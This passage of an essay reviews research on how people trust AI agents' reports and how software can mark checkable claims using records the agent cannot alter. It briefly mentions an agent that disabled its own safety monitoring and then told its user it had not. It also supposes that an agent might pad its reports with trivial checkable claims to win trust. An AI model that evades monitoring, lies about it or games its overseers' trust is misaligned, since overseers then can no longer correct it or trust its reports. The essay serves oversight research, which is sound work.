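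People may rely on AI most when they are least able to check it. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, asked 258 people to plan three trips each, keeping both time and cost low. For each trip, they chose a route, saw an AI system's suggestion, and could then change their choice. The AI was right on two of the three trips.

The researchers gave some participants a diagnostic task, in which they planned a trip to take right away and saw exact values for everything that affected it. Others had a prognostic task, in which they planned a trip two weeks ahead and saw ranges, estimates and probabilities, such as a low chance of rain. The researchers also varied complexity by giving people four, eight or twelve features to consider.

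| Average share of decisions | Trip now | Trip in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's route after first disagreeing | 22% | 31% |
| Ended up right after first disagreeing | 56% | 45% |
| Right overall | 72% | 60% |
| Final choice matched the AI's | 60% | 54% |

People who planned ahead deferred to the AI more often, but they were worse at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. The AI alone would have scored 67%. People with exact figures scored higher than that, but people with uncertain figures scored lower, so on average they would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

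In uncertain tasks, people switched to the AI's route more often when they disagreed with it, but their final choices matched it less often, presumably because they disagreed with it more often to begin with. The last row therefore complicates the usual summary that people "relied more" on the AI in these tasks. The effect of uncertainty also depended on complexity. With four or eight features, people relied on the AI less appropriately when the task was uncertain, but with twelve features they relied on it more appropriately.

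Salimzadeh and colleagues also gave participants a standard questionnaire about trust in automation. Neither uncertainty nor complexity significantly affected the answers. If they had used only the questionnaire, they would have concluded that uncertainty made no difference. Similarly, the shop's owner might say that she trusts the agent as much as ever while checking its forecasts less closely than its test results.

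The experiment is a reasonable stand-in for the difference between A and D. Exact figures let a participant work out the best route and so check the AI's suggestion, while ranges gave them less to check it against. But participants chose a single route rather than reading a report that mixed the two sorts of claim.

### Where the evidence on trust conflicts

Older research on advertising suggests that people are more suspicious of claims they can't check. Economic theory predicts that sensible buyers will doubt a claim they can check only by using the product, such as how long a battery lasts, more than one they can check before buying, such as a price, because an advertiser has more to gain by lying about the first. Ford, Smith and Swasy tested this prediction in *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims* (1990), and the people in the study behaved as predicted. They also doubted subjective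 claims more than objective ones. If the shop's owner reasoned the same way, she would be harder to convince of D and E than of A.

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for tasks that seemed objective. According to its abstract, the evidence came from four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion.

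However, it is easy to change how objective a task seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One just mentioned the algorithm, and the other added that studies showed objective, quantifiable data to be the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second, although the advice was no easier to check. An agent could also make E seem more objective by writing that the new design "scores 34% higher on maintainability". Unless the agent also says how it computed the score, the number makes a judgment look like an observation.

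*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) did not find the same reluctance. Participants judged answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers. The six years between the studies may explain part of the difference, since chatbots had become familiar by 2025. The tasks also differed: Castelo and colleagues studied whether people would use an algorithm, whereas Antoniou's participants had an answer in front of them and could judge it on its merits, as an overseer with a finished report can.

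The conflict between the results for Ford's shoppers and the trip planners is harder to resolve, but several differences could explain it. Shoppers know that an advertiser wants their money, and they may not suspect an AI system of a similar motive. Shoppers can also ignore an advertisement, while the trip planners had to pick some route. Uncertainty made the AI's suggestions harder to check, but it also made the planners' own guesses worse, and Salimzadeh and colleagues think that people deferred because they had lost confidence in themselves. Finally, Ford and colleagues measured what people said they believed, while the trip planners' reliance changed only in their behaviour.

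Like the trip planners, the shop's owner has to make a decision without a good forecast of her own, in her case whether to run the January sale. She may well tell a surveyor that predictions are unreliable and then plan the sale around D.

### Whether readers can tell the kinds apart

All of this assumes that readers notice what kind of claim they are reading. The Pew Research Center tested this in a 2018 survey, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, which asked 5,035 American adults to sort short news-style statements as factual or opinion. Pew defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not the respondent thought it was accurate. Only 26% correctly sorted all five factual statements, and 35% did so for all five opinions. Most people got at least three of the five right in each group, which is only a little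 better than guessing.

Mettler and Mondak found a similar result in *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024), where they surveyed 2,500 Americans on twelve statements. About 46% of respondents did no better than chance. Both surveys used political statements, and in both, people's party loyalties affected their answers. Party loyalty is unlikely to affect how the owner reads the agent's report on database indexes, so she might do better than the respondents did. But she may not know enough about databases to see that B is an inference.

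Pew also found that people who called a statement factual overwhelmingly thought it was accurate, despite the definition they had read. Readers could easily misread a mark in the same way, taking "you can check this" to mean "this is true".

### The gap between reliability and trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured two gaps in how well people judge a model's answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

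In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. In a work report, the effect of length could make readers more confident in the wrong claims. "All 312 tests pass" needs no explanation, but an agent may write three paragraphs defending B or E.

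An overseer shouldn't simply adopt the model's confidence, because the model may be overconfident. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at trivia, at predicting football games and Academy Awards, and at an image-guessing game. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance, so a person could match a model's confidence exactly and still trust it too much. The models are now old, but matching a model's confidence is still different from matching its accuracy.

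The Kosmos figures show why telling more reliable kinds of claim from less reliable ones matters as much as having the right average level of trust. Of the 102 statements, 79.4% were right. A reader who gave every statement a 79.4% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated on average, but she would underrate the data-analysis statements by 6 percentage points and overrate the synthesis statements by more than 21.

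Such errors would change which claims she checks. Suppose that Kosmos's error rates held for the shop's agent, that a false claim would cost the shop $2,000, and that checking B would take half a day of the engineer's time, which costs $500. At the overall error rate of 20.6%, the expected loss from leaving B unchecked is $412, so she would skip the check. At the 42.1% rate for synthesis claims, the expected loss is $842, so she would check B. Nobody has measured these rates for database repairs, but a company could estimate its own by recording how often each kind of claim its agents make turns out to be false.

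No study measures both reliability and trust for all four kinds of claim. The danger seems modest for observations, because they are fairly reliable and an overseer can catch many of the errors. Inferences are more worrying because they were often wrong in the Kosmos reports and are easy to mistake for observations when an agent writes them in the same flat tone as its measurements. With forecasts, people may trust a good forecaster too little or a poor one too much, and they will have trouble telling which mistake they have made. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026), on AI predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress, notes that a forecast months or years ahead gives doctors no immediate feedback to help them adjust their trust.

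### Credit that spreads from one claim to another

When people get little feedback on an AI's forecasts, they may base their trust in them on other things, such as how well the AI did on other tasks. Decision theorists would call this a mistake if the tasks are unrelated, because it violates a principle called choice independence. Suppose a person would give task 1 to an AI that is good at both task 1 and task 2. They should also give it to an AI that is just as good at task 1 but bad at task 2, provided that performance on one task carries no information about performance on the other.

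Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 611 people who played farmers. Each participant used three environmental readings to predict how much extra water two fictional crops would need. For one crop, they received a simple rule that made them fairly accurate. For the other, they had to work out a rule from experience, and did worse. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops in some versions of the experiment, and made systematic errors on one crop in others.

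Participants violated choice independence by letting the AI's errors on one crop affect how much they delegated the other. When the AI erred on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop to it less often, even though its predictions for that crop were as good as before. When it erred on the easy crop, they delegated the hard one to it more, which made better use of it. Perhaps seeing the AI fail at something they could do themselves encouraged them to divide the work.

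The second result seems unlikely to carry over to the shop's report, where it would mean that an engineer who found A to be false might rely more on D. A false statement that all the tests passed suggests carelessness or dishonesty, which could affect the whole report, whereas a poor crop forecast suggests only that the AI is bad at forecasting that crop.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured the carry-over more directly. They had 240 people work through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with what appeared to be the same AI. The researchers scripted its outputs so that its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants estimated its accuracy as they went along and decided for each item whether to accept its output or do the work themselves, for a total of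 7,200 trials.

People carried part of their estimate from one task into the next. If one person finished a task with an estimate 10 percentage points higher than another's, that person's first estimate for the next task was typically 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

Suppose the engineer thinks the agent is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it get seven of ten claims right. She then checks ten more claims and finds nine true. Under Bayes' rule, she should pool the two sets, which gives 16 out of 20, or 80%. If she updates at half the rate, she reaches only 75%.

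Together these findings suggest that confirming an agent's observations would make an overseer trust the forecasts beside them somewhat more. Suppose the engineer checks the agent's marked claims for a few months, and her confidence in them rises from 80% to 95%. If trust carried over from observations to forecasts as much as it did between tasks in the study by Biswas and colleagues, her confidence in forecasts like D would rise by about 5 points before any forecast could be checked. This is an extrapolation, since the study compared separate tasks, not different kinds of claim in one report. The effect could be larger within a report, where every claim comes from the same agent in the same voice.

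Marks might add to the problem because they make observations easier to confirm. The engineer could check dozens of marked claims before the next January sale tested the agent's forecasts, so she would judge those forecasts mostly by how accurate its observations had been. An agent that gained from her trust would also have a reason to pad its reports with true but trivial marked claims, such as how long the test run took.

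Some of that credit may be deserved, however. An agent that counts its tests correctly may also be more careful when it forecasts January's traffic, and if so, the engineer is right to treat the correct count as evidence about the forecast. A company with many such reports could check this by comparing how often forecasts came true in reports whose observations all held up and in reports where at least one observation failed. If 80% of forecasts in the first group came true and 72% in the second, observations that all held up would justify about 8 points of extra trust in a forecast. If the rate was 75% in both groups, they would justify no extra trust.

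## How a model sorts its claims, and where it gets the line wrong

An overseer can trust observations and forecasts to different degrees only if she can tell them apart. In a report of forty claims, a model will usually have to sort them. Fact-checking researchers have automated similar work with programs that split a text into single claims, restore the context each claim needs, set aside whatever isn't factual, and classify the rest. Models split text well but have more trouble deciding whether anyone could check a claim.

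### Splitting the text and restoring context

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets out three criteria for extracting claims from a text. The text must entail each claim, meaning that if the text is true, the claim must be true too. Together, the claims must cover the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. Each claim must also keep enough context for a fact-checker to reach the right verdict.

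The two Microsoft researchers built a program called Claimify around these criteria. It gives a language model one sentence at a time, with some of the surrounding text. The model first decides whether any of the sentence is verifiable, and cuts the parts that aren't. It then looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If readers who had seen the context would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify discards the sentence. Otherwise, the model divides the sentence into claims that make sense alone, and puts any context it had to infer in square brackets.

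There can be more than one reasonable way to split a sentence into claims. A program could keep claim B in the shop's report (the slowdown came from a missing index) whole, or it could extract three claims: the pages had become slow, the database lacked an index, and the lack of an index made the pages slow. The engineer can confirm the first two in a few minutes from the server's logs and the database's change history, but the third takes half a day. Splitting B gives her two quick checks, but she might confirm the two marked claims and think she has confirmed the cause.

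No rule determines how far to split a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags contains the claim that California exists, and they left how finely to split claims out of their criteria. For marking, it is sensible to stop when every part of a claim needs the same check. "All 312 tests pass" could become 312 claims, but one command checks them all.

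Models rarely distort a text when they split it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Context left out of a claim matters when it would change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest supports government regulation. If a program extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find him opposing regulation of something else and call the claim false. Claim A (all 312 tests pass) has the same weakness because it omits the version tested. If a colleague edits the software on Tuesday and the engineer reruns the tests on Wednesday, a failure would not show whether the version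 the agent tested on Monday had passed.

Claimify would probably miss this problem. It can detect that "next year" is ambiguous, but it may not detect that a sentence has no date at all, as in "The unemployment rate decreased in California." An agent can avoid the problem more easily than a separate program can, because the version number and time of the test run are in its own logs and it can include them as it writes the claim.

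C (the repair changed no customer record) is ambiguous in a different way. "Customer record" could mean just a row in the customer table, or also the customer's orders and saved addresses. Checking the customer table would settle only the first meaning. Claimify discards a sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity like this, which happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any model tested. The owner cares about C, so rather than discard it, an agent should write the claim it tested, such as "No row in the customer table differs from Monday's backup."

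### Setting aside what is not factual

Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether Claimify recognised factual claims by comparing its output with three people's labels for 6,490 sentences from a Microsoft chatbot's answers. The labelling instructions treated opinions, advice, generic statements, interpretations and speculation as unverifiable. With practice, the labellers' agreement rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.72 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claimify matched their final labels on 91.8% of sentences, about ten percentage points more than the best of five other methods.

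A second test, on the pieces of information within each sentence, is closer to marking claims. Claimify left out 12.4% of the verifiable pieces and explicitly included 11.2% of the unverifiable ones. In a forty-claim report with fifteen checkable claims, those rates would produce about sixteen marks, three of them false, and leave two checkable claims unmarked. The real figures could well be worse, because a model decided which pieces were verifiable and the test covered only the 81% of sentences on which that model agreed with the human labellers. Claimify also judges whether a claim can be checked at all, not whether this engineer can check it today.

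Systems differ on which claims to exclude. Claimify's labelling instructions would probably exclude D (pages will load in under 200 milliseconds through the January sale) as speculation and E (the new design is easier to maintain) as opinion. The prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* accepts forecasts with an explicit condition. It also accepts some comparisons, such as a claim that one option is "more suitable" based on economic, physical or scientific factors, so E might count as verifiable.

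People also disagree about which claims can be checked. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of how to check chatbot conversations, annotators disagreed with the existing labels for 26.4% of the chatbot's turns, in most cases because they called a turn unverifiable that the original dataset had marked verifiable. But 34 of the 52 turns they moved to "unverifiable" contained factual claims that the evidence contradicted or didn't support, and the other 18 were mainly subjective or uncertain. A label that covers both false claims and subjective ones doesn't help an overseer decide what to check. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) found that annotators agreed on plain cases such as "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" and disagreed most often about claims with several possible readings.

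A fact-checking program can discard claims it classifies as unverifiable, because it only has to produce a list of claims to look up. A program that sorts the claims in a work report should leave D in the report, unmarked.

### Classifying the claims that remain

Some programs go on to sort claims into finer types. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports that AI systems write, use six types based on where the evidence for a claim is:

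- the claim cites a source itself;
- it relies on a source cited elsewhere in the same section;
- it relies on a source cited in an earlier section;
- it repeats something from the report, as a summary does;
- it needs no citation, because it is common knowledge or the author's own result;
- it needs a source but has none.

The first three types count as verifiable. To measure how well models apply the scheme, experts labelled 728 claims from two reports. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, where 100 is perfect. The models scored between 59 and 69 on the six types, and between 79 and 81 when they only had to separate verifiable claims from the rest. GPT-5.2, the larger of the two models, did no better than GPT-5-mini on the two-way split and worse on the six types, but two reports are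 too few to say much about which model is better.

The scheme would misclassify some of the shop's claims. Claim A is the agent's own result, so it needs no citation and falls outside the verifiable group, although the engineer can check it in minutes. If the agent added a link to the test log, Claim A would become verifiable. The types are useful for auditing citations, but they don't show what an overseer could check by running something herself.

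Han and colleagues also wrote a procedure that gives an uncited claim the citation of an earlier sentence it depends on. Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims had their own citation, and the procedure raised the share that the system could check to about 91%. In one example, a report cites a source for the efficiency of solar cells in laboratories, then predicts in the next paragraph that solar farms will need less land. The prediction inherits the citation, so the system has to test whether the source supports the prediction. An agent that passed marks from one claim to another in this way would need the same test. Without it, D could inherit a pointer to the December test log whether or not the log supports D.

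*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes another scheme, which labels an agent's statements by how the agent arrived at them. A medical agent would label a blood pressure of 120/80 as an observation and "low cardiovascular risk" as an inference. The scheme would correctly label B as an inference, but the engineer couldn't tell from the label whether she could check it.

### Models disagree about what a fixed check can settle

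*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which questions a fixed check can settle, using rules rather than claims. Software that supervises an AI agent has to sort the agent's rules into those a few lines of code can test and those somebody has to judge. One rule often needs both. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the two dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is "material". Rhodes therefore worked with single conditions.

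Each model had to label each condition "decidable" or "judgment", and could not hedge. A condition is decidable if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, gives the exact answer without interpretation. Calling a judgment condition decidable is like marking a claim as checkable now when it isn't, and the opposite error is like failing to mark a claim that is. The comparison is imperfect because a condition can be decidable before anyone can check it. "Pages load in under 200 milliseconds" is decidable as a rule, but nobody can settle D until January.

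The study covered 832 conditions. Of these, 200 were clear cases from two standard AI test sets, and 231 came from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Another 73 came from the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit, and the remaining 328 were synthetic. Four models labelled all of them: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Rhodes repeated the labelling with different instructions and rewordings, for about 22,000 labels in total.

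He measured agreement between pairs of models with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text. At least one of the four models dissented on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

The models also made opposite errors.

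| Model | Regulatory text: judgment called decidable | Regulatory text: decidable called judgment | Agent's rules: judgment called decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

On regulatory text, GPT-4o was so cautious that it almost never made the equivalent of a false mark, but it missed three-quarters of the decidable conditions. It differed from Llama largely in how readily it called a condition decidable. GPT-4o called 41 conditions decidable and Llama called 145, and all but two of GPT-4o's were among Llama's. On the agent's rules, GPT-4o called more conditions decidable than Llama did, so a developer couldn't rely on a fixed correction for each model's caution.

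All four models made more false-mark errors on the agent's rules than on regulatory text. Rhodes thinks this is because such rules look mechanical. One forbids the agent from setting a field named "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The field name makes this look like a simple lookup, but somebody still has to decide whether what the customer said was consent. An agent's work report probably has the same problem, since it is full of file names, counts and field names that make sentences look easy to check.

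The size of this shift is uncertain. Only 24 of the 73 agent conditions needed judgment, and 20 of those came from rules whose designers had specified both a fixed check and a judge. If those 20 count as decidable, only four judgment conditions remain. GPT-4o still made the most errors on those four and Opus the fewest, but four conditions are weak evidence. Llama's increase from 37% to 46% is small enough to be chance.

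Rhodes considers whether the models were just uncertain about hard cases. If so, he argues, each model should have given the same answer when he reworded a condition without changing its meaning. When he put neutral wording around the conditions, Opus changed its label on 33% of the disputed ones and 5% of the undisputed ones. The figures for GPT-4o were 44% and 7%. Sonnet's labels were unstable only when another model did the rewording, and Llama's changed little in either test. Rhodes grants that some conditions have no right label, because reasonable people would disagree about them too.

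More deliberation didn't help in the one case Rhodes tried, a small model that reasons at length before answering. It classified 92% of the agent's judgment conditions as decidable. It also made this error on 30% of the clear judgment cases, which concern the quality of an answer. These errors were most common for questions about mathematics and science and absent for writing and the humanities. Rhodes suggests that the model learned in training that mathematics and code have checkable answers, and then treated the quality of any answer in those fields as checkable too. If he is right, a coding agent might be especially likely to mark E.

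### Why more detailed instructions did not settle it

Rhodes tested the objection that the instructions were too vague, using a version more than three times as long as a plain restatement of the rubric, with a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. He had said in advance that a fall in disagreement of more than five percentage points on a real set of rules would support the objection. Disagreement fell by 31 points on the AI Act and 20 on FINRA, but did not change on the agent's rules.

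The models were often wrong even when longer instructions brought them into agreement. On 71 regulatory conditions, they disagreed under the original instructions but were unanimous under the longer ones. Their unanimous label was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for conditions on which they had agreed under the original instructions. The 71 conditions were harder, so a fairer comparison is the majority vote on the same 71 under the original instructions, which was right 49.3% of the time. The longer instructions did improve accuracy, but labeling all 71 conditions decidable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

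In 29 of the 30 errors, the models labeled a decidable condition a judgment. The instructions had made them cautious, so they agreed with one another by avoiding the label "decidable". Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct. Accuracy on the newly unanimous conditions rose to 75.9%, and the set of conditions on which the models became unanimous changed by about a third. A developer who wrote only one set of examples couldn't know which kind of result to expect.

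One weakness in this part of the study is that a language model assigned the "right" labels for the regulatory text. If that model called too many conditions decidable, the cautious labels could be better than they appear. Rhodes considers this unlikely, but several models in his study made the same error on other material.

He did compare the models with a person, who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all of them leaned towards caution and missed 45% to 85% of the rules the person considered decidable. The low agreement therefore doesn't depend on the model-assigned labels, but the finding that models err in opposite directions may hold only for single conditions.

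### Why a second model could not certify the line

Rhodes first tried to remedy this by testing the labels on 173 conditions from the AI Act. For each condition, a model wrote a short program to check compliance. Rhodes compared the program's verdicts with those of a reference judge, another language model, and accepted the condition as decidable if the two always agreed.

The test accepted 43 conditions, and 79.1% of them were decidable. For 16 of the 43, the judge gave the same verdict in every case, so a program that always gave that verdict would match it perfectly. All 16 happened to be decidable, which raised the overall percentage. Of the other 27, 66.7% were decidable, compared with 62.2% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdict varied. This is no clear sign of a benefit from the test, though a modest one could have gone unnoticed with only 27 conditions.

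Claim E shows what can go wrong. A model could write a program that counts lines of code and returns "easier to maintain" if the new design is shorter. A second model that also thinks shorter code is easier to maintain would reach the same verdict as the program every time. This would show that the verdict is reproducible, but it wouldn't help an engineer who finds the shorter code cryptic decide whether the new design is easier to maintain. In Rhodes's data, programs that had closely matched the judge on one set of cases also tended to match it on new ones, but their underlying conditions were not much more likely to be decidable.

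### COVER

Rhodes's second remedy, COVER (short for "corroborate-then-verify"), starts with a vote. Conditions that all four models call decidable go to the front of the queue. A model then writes a check for each condition, consisting of a few named facts to read from the record of the agent's actions and a rule that code applies to them. The check has to pass four tests:

1. **Structure.** It can't simply hand the whole question back to a model, as it would if its only "fact" were "the new design is easier to maintain".
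2. **Groundedness.** It has to read attested records, meaning data that the agent can't write to.
3. **Sensitivity.** Changing one of the facts has to be able to change the verdict.
4. **Invariance.** Rewording the record without changing its meaning must not change the verdict.

If a check fails any of these, the condition goes to a judge.

For C, a check that read the agent's own entry "customer rows changed: 0" would fail the second test, because it would only show that the agent agreed with itself. A check that compared the live customer table with the hosting company's backup would pass. For the third test, someone could alter one row in a spare copy and see whether the verdict changed. In some protocols, the model does none of the marking.

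Rhodes ran COVER on the 73 agent conditions, where voting had worked worst, using 36 invented records of an agent's actions.

| Method | Conditions accepted | Of these, decidable | Judge calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote | 41 | 34 (82.9%) | 56.2% |
| COVER | 20 | 17 (85.0%) | 27.4% |

Accepting every condition would have given a precision of 67.1%, the share that were decidable, and both methods did better. COVER rejected five of the seven conditions that the vote had wrongly accepted, but it also rejected many good ones. Rhodes had hoped COVER would beat the vote's precision while removing a similar number of judge calls, but it fell short. The difference in precision is tiny, since one more error among the 20 would have put COVER behind the vote. If marks had the same precision, about one in seven would be false.

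The invariance test is probably the weak point. A model still reads some of the facts from the record, and it can make the same bad judgment every time. One check relied on whether the agent had given "restructuring advice", which is a matter of interpretation, yet the model's answer never varied. Rhodes asked for each fact five times and looked for inconsistent answers, but this separated decidable conditions from judgments no better than chance. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only part of the question. One of the agent's rules had three requirements, but its check tested only one.

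COVER is still useful for a marking scheme because it produces a check that has already run. Even if the label is wrong, the engineer can read the check and see what it tests.

### From rules to an assistant's own claims

Rhodes tested how models sort other people's rules, which is the main limit on applying this study to marks. An agent that sorts its own claims may do better, because it has the logs and a memory of which comparison it ran. It may also do worse if it gains from appearing checkable. The 73 agent conditions all came from one credit agent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the provider has since withdrawn the Sonnet version, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. Newer models, or models rewarded for sorting well, could have lower error rates. Rhodes works for Confidential Core AI, a company in the field, although he reports several results that count against his own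 method.

Studies of fact-checking suggest that models have a similar difficulty with claims. For an experiment with human fact-checkers, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues planted six claims in an article about films, including one that the article's dataset could not settle. An automatic checker running on GPT-4.1 always called that claim either verified or misleading, never "unverifiable". Participants recognised the problem in three of the five verdicts they gave on it. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on one claim and five human verdicts.

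The checker was right in 44 of 45 cases on claims that the data plainly supported, but in only 12 of 29 cases on the two misleading claims. Participants were right in 15 of those 29. Most of the mistakes involved a sentence that correctly stated that dramas have the highest average rating, then concluded that audiences prefer serious stories. B similarly attaches a cause to facts that are easy to confirm.

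In larger tests, models also have trouble with claims that the evidence can't settle. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a competition on real claims from fact-checking organisations in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little or conflicting evidence. Models err in different directions on different material, as they did for Rhodes. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), models called too many claims false on the competition's dataset. On a set of social media claims about climate, they tended to answer "not enough information" when the evidence supported a claim in different words.

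Requiring two different kinds of checker to agree can reduce false approvals, but it can also reject many claims that should pass. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether software could trace the numbers in AI-written research papers to their sources. A language model approved 19 of 53 untraceable claims. When a stricter program also had to approve, 51 of the 52 claims that passed were traceable, but the strict program approved only about a third of the traceable claims. A marking scheme with those rates would place very few false marks but leave about two-thirds of the checkable claims unmarked.

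## Marks that software places from records the AI cannot change

Because models are unreliable at sorting their own claims, some designers use a separate program, which the model cannot alter, to decide whether a mark appears. The model only proposes a link between a claim and a piece of evidence, and the program compares the two. For claim A (all 312 tests pass), the agent would attach the identifier of a test run. The program would look up that run, compare the figures and show a mark only if they matched.

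The reader learns slightly more from such a mark than that the claim can be checked, because the program has already checked it and can show her the record it used. This would help the shop's owner more than the engineer, because the owner can't rerun the tests herself.

### Records the agent cannot write to

The design depends on attested records, which are logs or data fields from infrastructure the AI cannot write to, such as a test server whose results the agent can read but not edit. Rhodes's COVER procedure also required attested records.

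For claim C (the repair changed no customer record), the agent's own entry "customer rows changed: 0" cannot replace a record the agent is unable to change, because the agent might write that entry after comparing the wrong table or making no comparison.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the repair altered a customer record. If the agent always writes "0" after a clean repair, and also writes it in 90% of the cases where a record was altered, the entry lowers that chance only from 5% to 4.5%. If the database server keeps its own log and misses 1% of alterations, a server log that shows no alteration lowers the chance to about 0.05%.

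An agent's denial can also be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October case in which an agent weakened safety monitoring and then told the user it had not.

Most monitoring doesn't solve this problem. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, notes that commercial products collect their traces from the agent's own process or its operator's systems, so the code that misbehaves may also write the record. Figuera proposes that the receiving service write it instead. When the agent sent a command to the shop's database, the hosting company would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it for the agent's owner and post it to a public log that nobody can edit undetected. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a similar goal of preventing an agent or its operator from later denying or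 altering an entry without detection.

Under Figuera's scheme, an agent that never calls a service leaves no receipt, and a service could collude with the operator. Services also currently have no reason to issue receipts. The receipts hold only fingerprints of each command and its result, so the engineer could use one to confirm her copy of a command but not to reconstruct a missing command.

Even with good records, C is too loosely worded for a program to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that four things must be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The period matters for C because the shop stays open during the repair. Customers may change their own addresses that afternoon, and comparing the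 table before and after would count those changes too. A better version is "Between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on Monday, the agent's account changed no row in the customer table, according to the hosting company's change log."

Zhao's rule for such claims has three verdicts, which need different amounts of evidence. One logged change by the agent's account contradicts C, even if other records are missing. To support C, the log must have captured every change in those two hours. If the hosting company lost half an hour of the log and the rest shows no change by that account, C is undecidable. A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it can show that nobody altered the entries but not that every event was logged.

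### Matching a number to its source

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies the idea to single figures. In its example, a person asks a chatbot how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The model queries a database, which returns a structured claim containing an identifier, the indicator (GDP growth), the country, the year, the value 5.7 and the unit. The model then writes its answer with the number inside a tag that includes the identifier.

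Before the answer appears, a verifier looks up the identifier and compares the model's number with the stored one under a stated policy. The policy may require an exact match, or it may allow rounding, equivalents such as "K" for thousand, or a small difference if the model writes "about". A tagged number that matches gets a badge with details of the source, and one that fails gets a warning. A number with no tag gets no mark.

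| What the model writes | Rounding policy | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, tagged | One decimal place | Verified |
| 6%, tagged | Nearest whole number | Verified |
| 6%, tagged | One decimal place | Warning |
| 5.7%, no tag | Any | No mark |

The model can't add a badge to its own claims by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the program that draws the page ignores such text when deciding where to put badges. This is the main advantage over asking a model to place its own marks.

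The policy must be chosen carefully, though, because it can be too strict or too loose. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model sensibly rounded the database value 5.69201612823412 to 5.69%, and the exact-match policy produced a warning. Solatorio's introduction gives 6% as an example of a wrong answer when the official figure is 5.7%, yet the whole-number policy verifies it. Because that policy rounds both numbers before comparing them, it would also verify 6.4%.

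The comparison also leaves out the rest of the sentence. If the model wrote "Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7%" and attached the Philippine identifier, the number would match and the badge would appear. A reader could catch the error only by opening the source details. Solatorio leaves it to whoever builds the system to deal with misused identifiers.

It is also unclear how reliably models attach tags. Solatorio reports that prompting or light training produced "reasonable recall" in early experiments, but gives no rate. When a model omits a tag, the claim goes unmarked, which is usually less harmful than a false mark.

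### Checking claims by where they came from

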